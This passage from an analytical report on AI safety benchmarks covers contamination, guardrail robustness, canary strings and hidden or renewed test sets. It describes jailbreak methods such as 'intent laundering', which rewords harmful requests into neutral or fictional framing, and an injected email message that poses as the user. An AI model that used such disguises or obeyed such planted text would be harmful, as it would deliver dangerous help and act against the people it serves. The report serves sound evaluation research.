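No study here gives the developer a random half of the attacks, so the evidence is less clear. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, which are filters that decide whether a request is harmful before the main model answers it. It used 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The best filter overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, at 6.5 percentage points.

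The different mix of harmful and harmless prompts doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's drop. The public set included about 500 harmless prompts, which a filter should let through, while nearly all the new prompts were harmful. But even if Qwen3Guard let through every harmless public prompt, it must have caught about 85% of the harmful ones to reach 91.0% overall.

Young suspects that some filters had trained on the public prompts. But more than half of the new prompts presented the request as academic research or company business, while many public ones were well-known jailbreaks. Qwen3Guard may instead be bad at recognising harm in professional language. A better test would include both blunt and professional versions of the public and new prompts. If the filter failed on blunt new prompts too, contamination would be the more likely explanation.

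Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, kept the harmful aim of published prompts and changed the wording. A language model replaced loaded phrases such as "without getting caught" with neutral ones, and moved real people and institutions into an imaginary setting such as a game. Another model then judged whether the answers were both unsafe and practical. Average attack success rates across ten models rose steeply:

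| Public prompt set | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 88.1% |

Golchin and Wetter attribute these very large differences to models having learned to refuse alarming words. That could happen without any of these prompts in the training data, so the differences don't measure leakage. The rewriting is also a jailbreak. When the researchers allowed failed attempts to be revised, it succeeded at least 90% of the time on every model. The table therefore compares plain requests with disguised ones, which are harder to refuse. It is still good evidence that a low attack success rate on the original AdvBench is a poor guide to how a model responds to people who choose their words carefully.

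The study also shows that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts are nearly identical to at least one other, so the set contains less information than its size suggests. If it provided only as much information as 100 independent prompts, the clean result in the earlier example would be 1.7 times as likely from the acceptable model as from the unsafe one, instead of nearly 14 times.

Reflection's tests show that a well-known attack can almost always fail on some models and still often succeed on others. Each test planted the same published message in an email or another document. The message posed as the user and asked the agent to do something harmful first. In the larger test, it never worked on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Kimi K3 in 949 attempts per model, and it worked 0.1% of the time on GLM-5.3. It succeeded 32.5% of the time against gpt-oss-120b and 43.4% against Inkling 1T. The developers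 of the models with rates near zero may have trained them against this message or against the whole technique. Reflection rightly says that the results don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* introduced a benchmark after the first Gray Swan contest. That benchmark also quickly stopped being useful, as Claude models came to score almost perfectly on it. Anthropic had sponsored the contest, so the high scores may come from training on the contest's attacks. But Claude models also do well on the newer benchmark, which suggests that they improved more generally, unless Anthropic had access to the newer attacks too.

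### Marker text

A canary string is a unique piece of text that an organiser puts in every copy of a test. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. If a model reproduces the string, it has probably trained on one of those files. The method takes almost no effort, but *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that it relies on developers who know about the string and want to respect it. A developer that wants a higher score can delete the string and keep the questions. Someone who copies a question to a forum will probably leave out the string by accident.

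*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, includes the same string in its public files and its private questions. Its software searches a model's output for exact copies of the string, then for copies with a few characters changed. A model that reproduces the string may have trained only on the public files. The result would show that the private questions had leaked only if the model's developer never had access to the public files, which would be hard to establish. Using a different string for each set would make the result easier to interpret. With either approach, a model that doesn't reproduce a string may still have trained on the test.

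### Hidden prompts, delay and renewal

*AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons that combines public and hidden prompts. MLCommons paid suppliers to write the prompts rather than running a contest, but a contest could use the same design. The benchmark has 12,000 practice prompts for developers and 12,000 official prompts for scoring. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice set and provides the rest on request. It also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set while watching for overfitting.

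The practice and official prompts have the same design, so they are roughly equal in difficulty. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 1.0% of the practice prompts and 1.4% of the official ones, the difference is nearly three times its standard error, assuming the prompts are independent. That would be reasonable evidence that the developer had trained on the practice prompts. But a model that has learned to handle this style of prompt could do equally well on both sets and still fail when somebody asks in another way. Neither set imitates an expert attacker who adapts to the model's replies.

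Delayed release gives developers time to fix a flaw before criminals can copy the attack, and it keeps a test useful for longer. But it also prevents other researchers from building on the findings and from warning users about a flaw that the developer hasn't fixed. A delay protects a score only for models whose training data ends before publication. The 30-day delay in Gray Swan's 2025 rules is therefore too short to protect a benchmark that the company wants to use for a year. Gray Swan also never publishes most of the attacks, which protects the benchmark better but gives outsiders less information.

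The most direct way to deal with old material is to replace it regularly. Dziemian and colleagues promised quarterly updates, and Gray Swan has more than kept that promise. The second contest's $40,000 in prizes is about $15 per attack in its benchmark. Four such contests a year would cost $160,000 in prizes, plus the cost of staff, computing and designing new scenarios.

Renewing the scenarios also makes results harder to compare across rounds. If the average attack success rate falls from 5% to 3% between two rounds, the models may have improved or the scenarios may have become harder for attackers. An organiser can separate these effects by including a few unchanged older models in every round. Contributors would then spend some time attacking models that few people still use, so the organiser might have to pay extra for that work.

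### Checking a secret test

Keeping a test secret helps prevent developers from training on it, but also hides the organiser's mistakes. For example, outsiders couldn't have found most of the errors in Epoch AI's unpublished mathematics problems. A secret safety test might similarly contain attacks that do no real harm, or a judge that accepts nonsense.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website covering 17 benchmarks and 78 models, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Gray Swan also promises to publish every result, which would stop developers from hiding bad scores. The site reports that attacks seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded in a single attempt 5.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Readers can't examine the attacks or the harmful answers, which nobody should publish, so they have to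 trust the comparison of a company that does business with the developers it tests.

Organisers could at least say more about how they protect a test. Angulo and colleagues propose publishing a short form with every score, covering the types of question, the effort put into getting good answers from the model, the protection against contamination, and whether the test has been renewed. "Unknown" is a valid answer. They checked 41 documents from developers and researchers and found that only 13% reported that effort and none dealt with all five routes. The two readers often disagreed about when a question applied, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

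A form still doesn't let anyone check the answers. Publishing a small random sample would help, as would releasing whole tests once newer ones have replaced them. If the attacks are still dangerous, the organiser can give the full set to an independent body. The British and American institutes already have all the data from Gray Swan's second contest and could rerun its attacks to check the ranking. But both advised on the scoring and their staff co-wrote the paper, so an institute that had no part in the contest would be a more convincing auditor.
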